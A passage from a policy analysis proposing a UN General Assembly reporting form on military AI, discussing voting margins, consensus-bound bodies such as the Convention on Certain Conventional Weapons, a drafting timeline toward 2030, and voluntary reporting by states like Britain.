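One opponent can do little at the first and sixth steps, as a recent vote shows. From 2022 to 2025, states adopted a yearly text on the illegal trade in small arms without a vote. In October 2026 the First Committee approved it by 178 votes to 1, with the United States opposed, as 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026) reports. But the approval did not oblige the United States to do anything.

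A reporting form that passed on a divided vote would therefore be easy for nuclear-armed states to ignore. CNews reports that another Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on civilian AI in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the form could pass by a similar margin. The sponsors would do better to seek votes from some of the states that would have to complete the form, even if that meant weakening question 3.

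The drafting panel is the weakest point in the process. UN expert groups normally adopt their reports by consensus, and one on cybersecurity ended in 2017 without a report because its members could not agree. To reduce this risk, the Assembly could put the six questions in the resolution itself and have the panel write only the instructions. It did this for the arms register in 1991, when it listed the seven categories of weapons in the resolution and asked a technical panel to work out the details.

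If the sponsors used a body that decides by consensus, one state could block nearly every step. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject. But in November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, agreed only to continue their discussions for up to two more years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from countries including the United States and Russia. The parties also failed to review how states were carrying out the convention, and a reporting system needs that kind of review to be useful. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling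 this failure "very unfortunate".

The Board will make its final recommendations in June 2027, so a resolution that autumn could draw on them. If UNODA collected views in 2028 and a panel drafted and tested the form in 2029, the Assembly could adopt it at the end of that year. The first reports would then be due in May 2030, a year before the next NPT review conference. Any dispute over money or the panel's membership would delay this schedule.

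A willing government could report now, because any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to circulate a letter as an Assembly document, and paragraph 4 of resolution 80/23 provides an agenda item for it. Britain, for example, could answer much of questions 1 and 4 from what it has already published about the Prime Minister's authority and its reviews of military AI. It voted against the resolution, but it could send the letter without changing that position.
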